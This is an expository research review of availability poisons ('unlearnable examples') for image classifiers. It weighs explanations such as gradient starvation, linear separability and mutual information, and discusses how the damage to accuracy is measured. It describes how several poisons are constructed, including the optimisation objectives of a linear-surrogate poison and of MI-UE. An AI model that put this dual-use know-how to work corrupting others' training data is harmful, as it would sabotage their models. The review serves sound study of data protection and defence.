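Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this idea by brightening every dog photograph and darkening every cat photograph. A network trained on these photographs correctly classified 100% of new ones altered the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. The alterations were in effect a class-wise availability poison, although the researchers were studying how networks learn. Accuracy may have fallen below the 50% expected from guessing because unaltered photographs also differ in brightness, and the network still used brightness to classify them, often wrongly.

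In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two features of unequal strength when learning one affects learning the other. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel approximation and covers classification with two classes.

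A slight change in the training data can make a network rely on one feature instead of two. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. At first no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points just enough to leave a narrow straight gap. The network now used only the horizontal position, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary.

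They also tried to prevent the starvation by keeping the network from becoming too confident, which should let it learn more features if the loss of gradient is to blame. Their method replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalized network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes.

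This is good evidence for the fourth step because Pezeshki and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. The evidence is limited because the shortcut was a visible colour that did not always match the label, and because they adjusted the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, as is usual for this task.

Starvation concerns the speed of learning, but *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) presents evidence that very long training does not undo it. In its experiments, the shortcut was wrong for some training examples, while another feature was always right. Even after the training loss had fallen to around one billionth, the model used the shortcut where it worked and memorized the exceptions. The paper attributes this to the tendency of gradient descent to end at the boundary with the widest margin for a given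 size of weights. A feature with large values, like the pattern in the two-feature example, gives more margin for the same weight, so the network may prefer the shortcut at the end of training as well as at the beginning.

### When the pattern is moved or missing

Networks trained on the one-pixel poison often predict the pixel's label even when the pixel is moved to another photograph. Wu and colleagues measured how often by shuffling the perturbations among the CIFAR-10 training images, with each perturbation keeping the label of its original image. They ran the same test on error-minimizing noise. The table shows how often three ResNet-18s predicted the label assigned to each image. In the shuffled rows, this is the perturbation's label, so a network that doesn't use the perturbation should match it only about 10% of the time.

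| Tested on | Trained on clean images | Trained with error-minimizing noise | Trained with one-pixel poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.96% | 25.16% | 15.48% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 94.00% | 99.99% | 15.54% |
| Error-minimizing noise, shuffled | 9.97% | 48.97% | 10.15% |
| One-pixel poison | 99.52% | 25.07% | 99.97% |
| One-pixel poison, shuffled | 9.82% | 10.35% | 72.43% |

The network trained on clean images classified images by the photograph. It also classified nearly all of the poisoned images correctly with their perturbations in place, so the poison had left the objects recognizable. The other two networks often classified images by the perturbation, even though the photograph beneath it usually showed an object of a different class.

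Neither network followed the perturbation every time. Error-minimizing noise may depend partly on the image it was made for. For the one-pixel poison, the test may explain part of the shortfall, because Wu and colleagues define the perturbation as the difference between the planted colour and the original one. Adding that difference to another photograph does not reproduce the planted colour exactly. The results don't show what the networks relied on in the remaining cases.

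Huang and colleagues added class-wise error-minimizing noise to the birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The trained network assigned almost all clean birds to other classes, but it did not mistake other animals or vehicles for birds. This would be expected if the network had learned to recognize birds by the noise. Without the noise, a clean bird gets a higher score for whichever other class it most resembles.

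Yu and colleagues repeated the test with one randomly chosen class. The network recognized only 2.4% of that class's clean test images after training with error-minimizing noise, and 2.7% with their hypercube patches. Its accuracy on the other classes stayed above 94%. When the poisoner alters all ten classes, every clean image lacks the planted cue for its class, no class has an advantage, and accuracy falls to about the level of guessing.

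Wu and colleagues also compared a network trained on the one-pixel poison with a normally trained one. After the first convolutional layer, the poisoned network's response to images was weaker and showed much less of the object. This is a visual impression from a few examples, but it suggests that the network had not learned semantic features, rather than learning them and then ignoring them.

### Distance from the starting weights

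A simpler rule should require less change to a network's weights. Wu and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between a ResNet-18's current and initial weights. When the network first reached 90% training accuracy, this distance was much smaller with the one-pixel poison than with clean images. They link this result to earlier findings that gradient descent in large networks tends to find solutions close to the initial weights.

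The short distance the weights move during training is consistent with the planted pattern being an easy shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the network learns the shortcut because it lies close to the initial weights. When a network fits its data in fewer updates, its weights have less time to move, so the short distance may just be another sign of fast learning.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) plots the path of a very small model trained on a toy task with one-pixel poisons and finds that it reaches a minimum indirectly. This is compatible with the previous finding, since a winding path can end close to where it began, but a model with so few weights may also behave differently from a ResNet-18.

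### Cases where the object comes first

Two observations don't fit the simple account in which a network learns the pattern first and the object second. A ResNet-18 trained on images with fine class-wise random noise is fairly accurate early in training and fails only later, so it must have learned something about the objects first and then lost it. Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 and continued its training on the one-pixel poison. Such a network classifies 99.52% of the poisoned images correctly from the start (see the table above), so it has little loss left to reduce, yet it still ended up failing on clean images.

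Starvation can explain why a network fails to acquire semantic features, but not why it would lose features it already has. Wu and colleagues note that the loss surface around the poisoned solution is unusually flat, which would make that solution hard to leave once training reaches it. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, may help training get there. In the two-feature example, the classifier needs a weight of 4 to reach a margin of 4 using only the shape, but a weight of just 1.33 using only the pattern. Weight decay would therefore favour the pattern even after the classifier had learned the shape. This is plausible for a ResNet-18, but neither experiment isolates the effect of weight decay.

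## Is linear separability the whole explanation?

Yu and colleagues describe linear separability as the "workhorse" of availability poisons, but it is only part of the explanation. Later experiments show that linearly separable perturbations are often enough to make a model fail on clean data, but that a poison can work without them and that separability is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses.

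### Perturbations alone or whole images?

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) defines a dataset's linear separability rate as the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach on it. The dataset can be either the perturbations alone, each with the label of its image, or the complete poisoned images. Complete images are usually harder to separate, because the classifier has to respond to the perturbation despite the photograph beneath it. Yu and colleagues tested perturbations alone, but someone training a model normally has only the complete images.

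This difference explains most of a disagreement about adversarial poisons. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, 2023) and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, 2026) trained linear classifiers on both kinds of data. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 training examples each classifier fitted.

| Measured by | Version of the adversarial poison | Perturbations alone | Whole poisoned images | Clean images |
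|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Untargeted | 91.5% | – | 49.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100% | – | 49.9% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100% | 62.40% | 53.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | 86.53% | 56.96% | 47.99% |

Zhu and colleagues write that adversarial poisons are about as hard to separate as clean data. Their figures support this for whole images but not for the perturbations, which a linear classifier fits well in all three papers. The gap between 86.53% and 100% may be because Zhu and colleagues used the untargeted version. Their classifier may also have been further from the best possible fit, since it fitted fewer clean images too.

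The results for NTGA, the poison based on the neural tangent kernel, are harder to reconcile. Both papers tested linear classifiers on whole images, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted only 31.48% of them, while Zhu and colleagues fitted 95.02%. Training can miss the best linear classifier, so each figure is only a lower limit on the share that a linear classifier could fit. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also removed from the NTGA images whatever a linear classifier had learned, which restored most of the lost accuracy. A linear classifier can therefore probably find the pattern, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

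### When separable perturbations do little harm

Yu and colleagues concluded from the success of their hypercube patches that linear separability is sufficient for a poison to work. But their noise without patches was also linearly separable, and it failed once the trainer cropped and flipped the images.

Networks without convolution provide further exceptions. Zhu and colleagues tested the poison from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. A linear classifier perfectly fitted both its perturbations and the whole poisoned images. After training on the poison, a ResNet-18 reached 11.25% accuracy on clean images, while a three-layer fully connected network reached 56.55%, compared with 62.12% after ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues measured separability on images in their original position but trained the networks on randomly cropped and flipped ones. A convolutional network applies the same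 filters everywhere in the image, so it can probably recognize a shifted pattern more easily than a fully connected one.

Linear separability is therefore sufficient only if the pattern survives the trainer's changes to the images and the trainer's network can still detect it.

### A poison computed with a linear classifier

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published in January 2026, uses separability to make a poison cheaply. The surrogate is a linear classifier, which multiplies the 3,072 colour values of an image x by a table of weights W to get ten class scores. The poisoner trains it briefly on clean images, freezes it, and then updates each perturbation 30 times within the 8/255 budget:

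```
minimize over δ     0.9 · L( δ·W, y )  +  0.1 · D( (x − δ)·W, uniform )

released image      x − δ
```

L is the usual classification loss, so the first term makes the classifier predict the correct class from δ alone. D measures how far the predicted probabilities are from 10% for every class. The second term is meant to hide the object by pushing the classifier's predictions on the released image toward those equal probabilities.

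The poisoner subtracts δ instead of adding it. Suppose the classifier scores a photograph of a cat 3 for "cat" and 1 for "ship", and scores δ alone 4 for "cat" and −4 for "ship". A linear classifier's scores add up, so the released image scores 3 − 4 = −1 for "cat" and 1 + 4 = 5 for "ship". The image keeps the label "cat", and the trainer's network can learn that −δ means "cat". In this respect the method resembles an adversarial poison made with a very simple surrogate.

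A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 12.77% accuracy on clean ones. Four other convolutional networks reached between 14.05% and 20.32%, even though the surrogate has no convolutional layers. The ResNet-18's accuracy was 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on the ImageNet subset. Making the CIFAR-10 poison took about 40 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 11 hours for adversarial poison on the same equipment.

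The recognizable pattern causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. In a separate comparison, the first term alone lowered accuracy to 13.12%, while the second term alone left it at 90.71%. When the researchers shuffled the perturbations among the training images, the trained network gave the perturbation's label for 96.60% of the images.

### Do the poisoned images teach anything about clean ones?

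*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also compares the weight updates that clean and poisoned images produce. For each batch, it measures the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss on the clean images and the gradient on their poisoned copies. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. At 0 they are orthogonal, and a small gradient step that lowers the loss on the poisoned images barely changes the loss on the clean ones.

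| Pass through the training data | Linear-surrogate poison | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.634 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.561 | −0.117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.234 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.395 | 0.341 |
| 10 | −0.082 | −0.001 | −0.017 | −0.039 |

By the tenth pass, the similarity between the gradients on poisoned and clean images was between −0.1 and 0.1 for all eight poisons tested, so fitting the poisoned images no longer helped with the clean ones. The paper's theory assumes that these gradients are orthogonal throughout training, but they were far from orthogonal earlier. During the first few passes, an update that fitted adversarial or autoregressive images would also have lowered the loss on clean images.

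Orthogonal gradients explain why a network stops improving, but not why its accuracy collapses. If fitting the poison had no effect on the clean loss, the network would keep what it learned in the early passes. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that accuracy with autoregressive noise peaked early and then fell to roughly chance.

### A poison that is not linearly separable

Autoregressive noise also shows that a poison can work without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, and it classified only 39.58% of them correctly, compared with 53.88% for clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean ones. For each of the ten other poisons, the same linear test classified at least 99.9% of the perturbations correctly. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on autoregressive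 noise and got a similar result, 42.09%.

The reason is probably that an autoregressive rule still holds when every value changes sign. Under the rule "each value equals the last but one", both of these sequences are valid:

```
 4    8    4    8    4
−4   −8   −4   −8   −4
```

If the random starting values are equally likely to be positive or negative, each class contains a pattern and its negative equally often. A linear score that rises when the pattern is present falls by the same amount when its negative is present, so no linear classifier can reliably put both in the same class. A convolutional filter that checks the rule still gives zero for both. The linear classifier may have done better than the 10% expected from guessing because its 30,720 weights let it partly memorize the 50,000 training examples.

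Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose that the perturbations only have to be simple for a network to separate, which is a weaker condition than linear separability. They suggest that most optimized poisons are linearly separable because this is an easy solution for the optimization to find, not because a poison requires it.

What counts as simple depends on the network. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, autoregressive noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41% and a vision transformer's to 24.16%. Fully connected networks with two and three layers did about as well as after ordinary training. LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, reached 73.33%, compared with 80.68% when trained on unaltered data, so convolution alone doesn't make a network as vulnerable as ResNet-18. The weaker condition fits these results, but it can't be used to predict which poisons will work without a way to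 measure simplicity for a given network.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* offers another explanation involving linearity, suggesting that poisons make the trained network behave more like a linear model even if they were not designed to. The paper tests this by moving every colour value of a test image by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. One such step works well against a linear model because the best direction is the same everywhere, so the paper treats a large drop in accuracy as a sign of linearity.

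When half the training images carried the linear-surrogate poison, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained only on clean images. The seven other poisons also increased the drop, by 9.6 to 25.4 points. But autoregressive noise caused one of the largest increases, 25.2 points, although a linear classifier cannot recognize it. The test may therefore be detecting reliance on faint patterns, which makes a network easy to mislead with small changes whether or not it behaves linearly.

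### Why do deeper networks lose more?

Zhu and colleagues found that a linear shortcut harms a linear classifier much less than a deep network. If the linear shortcut were all that mattered, the linear classifier should lose much of its accuracy too. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on unaltered images, on images with error-minimizing noise, and on images poisoned by Liu and colleagues' game-theoretic generator. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above chance (10%) the error-minimizing noise removed.

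| Network | Unaltered images | Error-minimizing noise | Game-theoretic generator | Share lost to error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 39.13% | 32.09% | 33.41% | 24% |
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 22.08% | 51% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.41% | 29.63% | 17.33% | 63% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 13.30% | 77% |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% | 15.80% | 80% |
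| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 12.04% | 83% |

Deeper networks start with higher accuracy, but they also lose a larger share of it. Separability alone cannot explain this, because the training images are the same in every row.

The result is still compatible with a planted shortcut. As in the two-feature example, a linear classifier can learn the pattern first and still classify clean images correctly, but a deep network that receives too little gradient may never learn the features its higher accuracy depends on.

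The table doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because its networks also differ in design and size. Zhu and colleagues made a closer comparison using five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. As depth increased, accuracy after training with error-minimizing noise fell only from 24.17% to 23.32%, while accuracy after ordinary training rose from 94.45% to 95.55%. More than half of the increase in the gap between the two therefore came from the rise in ordinary accuracy. The large differences are between very shallow networks and modern convolutional ones, and depth beyond 18 layers made little difference.

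### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues propose to explain the damage by a fall in mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

```
I(Z, Z')  =  E [ ln( p(Z, Z') / ( p(Z) · p(Z') ) ) ]
```

Z stands for the features of a clean image, meaning the numbers the network passes to its last layer, Z' for the features of its poisoned copy, and p for probability. Suppose there is only one feature, and it is high or low with equal probability. If the clean and poisoned versions always agree, the mutual information between Z and Z' is ln 2, or 0.693. If they agree 90% of the time, it is 0.368, and if they agree half the time, it is zero.

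The idea is that a network trained on poisoned images responds to the perturbation in them and to something else in clean images. The features it extracts from the two are then largely unrelated, so what the last layer learned from the poisoned features is of little use for classifying clean images.

A ResNet-18 has 512 such features, too many to estimate the mutual information directly. Zhu and colleagues therefore reduce each set to a single number by projecting it onto a random direction, estimate the mutual information from a 100-bin histogram, and average over 2,000 projections. They do this separately for each class and average the results. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

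The table lists their ResNet-18 results, including those for their own poison, MI-UE. The robust and stable forms of error-minimizing noise are designed to withstand adversarial training.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Mutual information | Fall from unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.45% | 0.7122 | – |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.6747 | 0.0375 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 0.6400 | 0.0722 |
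| NTGA | 23.11% | 0.6126 | 0.0996 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94% | 0.6290 | 0.0832 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.5622 | 0.1500 |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 14.78% | 0.5747 | 0.1375 |
| Game-theoretic generator | 12.04% | 0.5895 | 0.1227 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11.25% | 0.6094 | 0.1028 |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 0.5871 | 0.1251 |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.4969 | 0.2153 |

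The rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the fall in mutual information is 0.78, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the poisons were identical. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with linear separability, whose rank correlation with the loss of accuracy is 0.03 for perturbations alone and 0.28 for whole images. The comparison is slightly unfair because the figure for mutual information includes harmless random noise and the figures for separability do not. On the nine poisons used for separability, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70, still much higher.

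The evidence is weaker without MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. For the eight earlier poisons, the correlation is 0.57, and a random ordering would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Some individual results also fit poorly. NTGA and the transferable poison lowered mutual information by almost the same amount, but NTGA left accuracy about twice as high. The comparison omits the one-pixel poison and the class-wise blur, which would test the idea on very different kinds of patterns.

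The drop in mutual information also tracks the difference between shallow and deep networks. With error-minimizing noise, mutual information fell by 0.037 for the linear classifier and 0.072 for the ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues point out that a linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves, which a small perturbation barely changes, while a deep network can amplify small changes from layer to layer.

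### From a bound to a stronger poison

Mutual information is difficult to optimize directly, so Zhu and colleagues look for something easier to reduce. They assume that the poisoned features of each class roughly follow a normal distribution, and justify this by noting that normalization layers often give features a similar shape. Their proof then leads to this bound:

```
I(Z, Z')  ≤  (d/2)·ln(2πe)  +  ½ · E[ ln det Σ_y ]  −  H(Z' | Z)  +  error term
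```

Here d is the number of features, and Σ_y is the covariance of the poisoned features in class y, which measures their spread. H(Z' | Z) is the uncertainty about the poisoned features that remains when the clean ones are known. (The theorem as printed adds this term, but the proof subtracts it.) The error term depends on how far the features are from a normal distribution. Zhu and colleagues treat H(Z' | Z) as constant for a given poisoning method and training routine, so a smaller spread within each class lowers the bound.

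This step is doubtful because a change to the poison can alter both terms. For example, halving every poisoned feature lowers both the covariance term and H(Z' | Z) by d·ln 2, so the mutual information does not change.

MI-UE alternates between training a surrogate on the poisoned images and updating the perturbations. Its main loss term makes the features of images in the same class point in similar directions, and those of different classes in different directions. In simplified form, for one image compared with one image of its own class and one of another class:

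```
loss  =  ln( 1 + e^(10 · similarity to other class) / e^(10 · similarity to same class) )

similarities 0.4 and 0.5      loss 0.313
similarities 0.1 and 0.9      loss 0.0003
```

A smaller term reduces the distance between features. The resulting poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on the ImageNet subset, all close to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of a two-layer fully connected network to 17.82%, though a linear classifier still reached 36.60%. Generating the poison for CIFAR-10 took 3.6 hours, about 1.5 times as long as generating error-minimizing noise.

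MI-UE's success does not confirm the bound. The distance term reduces the spread of the features most directly, but accuracy was only 10.09% without it, compared with 51.65% without the direction term. The direction term reduces the spread but also pushes the classes apart, and a linear classifier can fit 99.89% of the finished perturbations. MI-UE could therefore work by planting an especially clear shortcut.

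### Cause or description?

The best evidence that mutual information has a causal role comes from adding a penalty on it to existing poisons. The penalty reduced mutual information further for both poisons tested, and accuracy fell to 15.62% instead of 24.17% with error-minimizing noise and to 10.01% instead of 11.21% with adversarial poison. But the penalty also changes the perturbations, and it may strengthen the shortcut in other ways. Error-minimizing noise with the penalty reduced mutual information more than adversarial poison without it (by 0.1786 compared with 0.1251), yet it lowered accuracy less.

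Similar falls in mutual information can also accompany very different losses of accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training, error-minimizing noise lowered mutual information by 0.0731, almost exactly as much as in ordinary training, but accuracy fell by only 0.53 points, compared with 70.28 in ordinary training. The falls in mutual information match partly because random noise alone lowers it more under adversarial training. Subtracting that effect leaves falls of 0.0207 in adversarial training and 0.0347 in ordinary training, which are still much closer than the losses of accuracy.

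Zhu and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that an upper limit on the error rate for clean images rises as mutual information falls. A higher limit allows for more errors, but the actual error rate may not rise with it.

Accuracy can collapse even when mutual information between the clean and poisoned data is at its maximum. If a feature is high in every poisoned cat and low in every clean cat, and the reverse is true for ships, each version of the feature determines the other, but a classifier trained on the poisoned images would get every clean image wrong. Adversarial poisons cause some errors of this kind.

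Zhu and colleagues' estimates would not reveal such a reversal, because they measure information only within each class. They show whether differences among clean cats match differences among poisoned cats, but not whether a clean cat's features still distinguish it from a ship. A network that relies on a planted pattern would probably show low mutual information within classes too, since its response to a poisoned cat would depend mainly on a pattern that clean cat images don't contain.

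## How is the damage measured, and what can the score hide?

Most comparisons between poisons use one number, the clean test accuracy of a network after full training on a completely poisoned dataset. Huang and colleagues treat a lower number as a more effective poison. To interpret it, one also needs to know how accurate guessing would be, and how accurate the same network is after ordinary training. For example, sample-wise error-minimizing noise left a ResNet-18 with lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but it removed a smaller share of the accuracy above chance:

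```
share removed  =  (ordinary − poisoned) / (ordinary − chance)

CIFAR-10          (94.77 − 19.93) / (94.77 − 10)   =  0.88
CIFAR-100         (70.96 − 14.81) / (70.96 − 1)    =  0.80
```

Researchers can calculate this because they have the clean test images. A trainer who scraped the data may have none.

### Why a trainer may see no damage

Trainers usually check a network on a validation set, but images held out from a fully poisoned collection carry the planted pattern too. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* compares accuracy on poisoned and clean validation images from CIFAR-10.

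| Poison | Poisoned validation images | Clean validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0% | 10.46% |
| 16 coloured regions | 100.0% | 15.27% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 99.99% | 10.02% |
| NTGA | 99.98% | 10.10% |
| Autoregressive noise | 99.98% | 13.63% |

In the last three rows, every image has its own perturbation. The networks still recognized perturbations they had not trained on, so they had learned a rule for each class instead of memorizing individual patterns.

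The validation score barely measures whether the model recognises the objects in the photographs. When the researchers raised or lowered every colour value in the poisoned images by half the full range, accuracy stayed above 90% for all five poisons. They report that the same shift greatly reduces accuracy for models trained on clean data.

A near-perfect score might make a trainer suspicious, since a ResNet-18 normally gets about 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. But a trainer using a newly collected dataset may not know what score to expect.

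### Final accuracy and peak accuracy

A poisoned network's accuracy changes during training, but a trainer can use early stopping, which means saving the weights after each pass through the data and keeping the copy that is most accurate on held-out images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore recorded two numbers in their 2022 comparison of 25 poisons: the final clean test accuracy after 100 passes, and the peak, the highest clean test accuracy after any pass.

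| Poison | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 250 steps | 8.15% | 57.30% |
| Adversarial, 100 steps | 11.59% | 45.02% |
| Adversarial, 250 steps with momentum | 12.36% | 70.20% |
| Class-wise random noise | 11.64% | 66.58% |
| Four coloured regions | 11.45% | 24.51% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 19.19% | 33.22% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 32.83% | 33.77% |

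The 250-step adversarial poison left the network with the lowest final accuracy of all 25 poisons, but stopping training after the eighth pass would have left it about seven times as accurate. Class-wise random noise and the four coloured regions look equally strong by final accuracy, but not by peak accuracy, the highest reached during training. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise looks weak by final accuracy, but it had the lowest peak of any sample-wise poison in the comparison.

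Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging poisons by the model's peak accuracy during training. They call early stopping a passive defence, because even a trainer who suspects nothing would normally keep the best copy of the model. This defence only works if the validation images are clean. If they were poisoned, accuracy on them would approach 100% as the network learned the pattern, so the trainer would probably keep a late copy that fails on clean images.

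A small clean sample would prevent this mistake. With 100 images, an accuracy of 57% has a standard error of about five points, so the trainer could easily tell that copy from one with 8% accuracy.

In this comparison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also noted the first pass after which the training loss was below 0.5, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. Poisons whose training loss fell below it sooner tended to have lower peaks. This fits the idea of gradient starvation, since a network that quickly learns the planted pattern has less time to learn about the objects. The researchers therefore suggest that poisoners should aim for a low loss early in training.

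The evidence for this is a correlation among 25 poisons that differ in many other ways, and several of them are variants of one design. Among the smooth low-frequency patterns, those with more frequencies took longer to learn and tended to have higher peaks. Among the coloured blocks, more regions generally made the pattern faster to learn but did not always lower the peak.

### Useful features behind a low score

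Low clean test accuracy doesn't show which part of a network failed. The last layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, so the network can fail because those features are useless or because the last layer gives useful features the wrong weights.

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues separated them with deep feature reweighting. They saved a copy of a ResNet-18 after each of 60 passes through a poisoned dataset. In each copy, they froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the original training set. The table shows the best accuracy from any copy next to the network's accuracy after ordinary training on the poisoned data.

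| Training data | Accuracy without retraining | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 35.97% |
| Adversarial poison | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Four coloured regions | 10.32% | 48.09% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Hypercube patches | 25.75% | 43.31% |
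| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Even random features allow 35.97% accuracy with a retrained last layer, so only higher results suggest that the network learned something useful from the poisoned images. The adversarial poison left the lowest accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. This supports the view that adversarial poisons are real features attached to the wrong classes, because a new last layer can attach them to the right ones. The network's features became more useful throughout training, even as its accuracy without retraining fell below chance.

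With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the network learned useful features only during the first few passes through the training data and then lost them, so a trainer would need to have saved an early copy of the network. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, the features were little better than random ones, and with class-wise error-minimizing noise, they were slightly worse.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that every poisoned network had a lower test loss after retraining than the random network. They take this as further evidence of useful features, but it is weak evidence because a lower loss could reflect more cautious predictions instead of better features. The random network's loss was 2.379, higher than the 2.303 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. It still classified 35.97% of the images correctly, so it must have been overconfident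 in many of its errors.

The results also vary with the network and the dataset:

- With a vision transformer, every poison gave better features than random weights, including class-wise error-minimizing noise (44.90% compared with 37.40%).
- With GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, autoregressive noise gave worse features than random weights (40.12% compared with 48.08%).
- On SVHN, only the adversarial poison beat random weights among the four poisons tested, but it did so by a wide margin (87.06% compared with 32.05%).

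A network with random weights is an easy baseline to beat. A harder test would compare these results with a whole network trained on only the 5,000 clean images.

### What this means for privacy

People who poison their photographs usually want them to be useless to a trainer. Low clean accuracy shows that the classifier works badly, but its weights may still contain useful information from the photographs. The experiment undermines the claim that a low test score means a model has learned nothing from the data. It concerns features for recognizing classes of objects, and does not show that anyone could reconstruct a particular photograph.

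Huang and colleagues had seen a similar gap with faces. Their noise largely kept a network from recognizing 50 protected people, but face verification with the same network still worked well for them, although somewhat less well than for others. Verification decides whether two pictures show the same person by comparing their features, without using the network's last layer.

In that test, the other 10,525 people's pictures were clean, and Huang and colleagues note that about a quarter as many people are enough to train a good feature extractor. When they altered everyone's pictures, verification did little better than guessing. The probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where guessing gives 0.5.

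The images may also remain useful for tasks the poisoner did not consider. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, error-minimizing noise had little effect on the performance of a single network trained to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and divide images into regions. A pattern that identifies the class of a whole image probably helps little in finding the boundaries between objects, so the network still has to learn from the picture.

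### A measure based on the training process

The same paper proposes a measure called "unlearnable distance", which uses the network's weights and training loss instead of test accuracy. After each training pass, the researchers search one layer at a time for the small change in weights that alters the training loss most. Weights count as learnable if the loss changes by more than a threshold calculated from clean training. The unlearnable distance is the average number of learnable weights during poisoned training, divided by the average during clean training. A value near zero is supposed to mean that the network learned little.

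On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.157 for the one-pixel poison, 0.187 for error-minimizing noise and 1.639 for adversarial poison. The paper concludes that adversarial poisons are not true unlearnable examples, because the network still learns from them, but incorrectly. Last-layer retraining gives this conclusion some support, since it also separates adversarial poison from error-minimizing noise.

The measure is harder to interpret on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, hypercube patches lowered accuracy to 4.40% and the one-pixel poison lowered it to 3.30%, but their ratios were 1.796 and 1.430, respectively. The training loss may also respond weakly just because the network already fits its training images. The ratio would then partly measure how quickly the network fits the poison.

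The comparison between network types appears to contain an error as well. For adversarial poison on a vision transformer, the paper gives a ratio of 0.584 and describes this as a reversal of the usual trend. But its counts, 1.94 with the poison and 1.15 without, give a ratio of 1.69. Dividing by the clean count for ResNet-18 instead gives the printed value.

### The same poison with different scores

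Papers often report very different scores for nominally the same poison. The table compares the clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 reported in the paper that introduced each poison with the accuracy measured in later tests.

| Poison | Original paper | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2022 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* | *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* |
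|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 19.93% | 32.83% | 24.56% | 26.52% | 10.02% |
| Adversarial poison | 6.25% | 8.15% | 7.96% | 29.85% | – |
| Hypercube patches | 13.54% | – | 25.75% | 10.23% | – |
| NTGA | 33.29% | – | 40.78% | – | 10.10% |
| One pixel | 15.56% | – | 15.35% | 11.98% | – |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.75% | – | 13.77% | – | 13.63% |

The choice of test images cannot explain such large differences, because an accuracy of 20% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. The training routine is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the training data with an initial learning rate, which scales each weight update, of 0.025. Three of the later tests started at 0.1.

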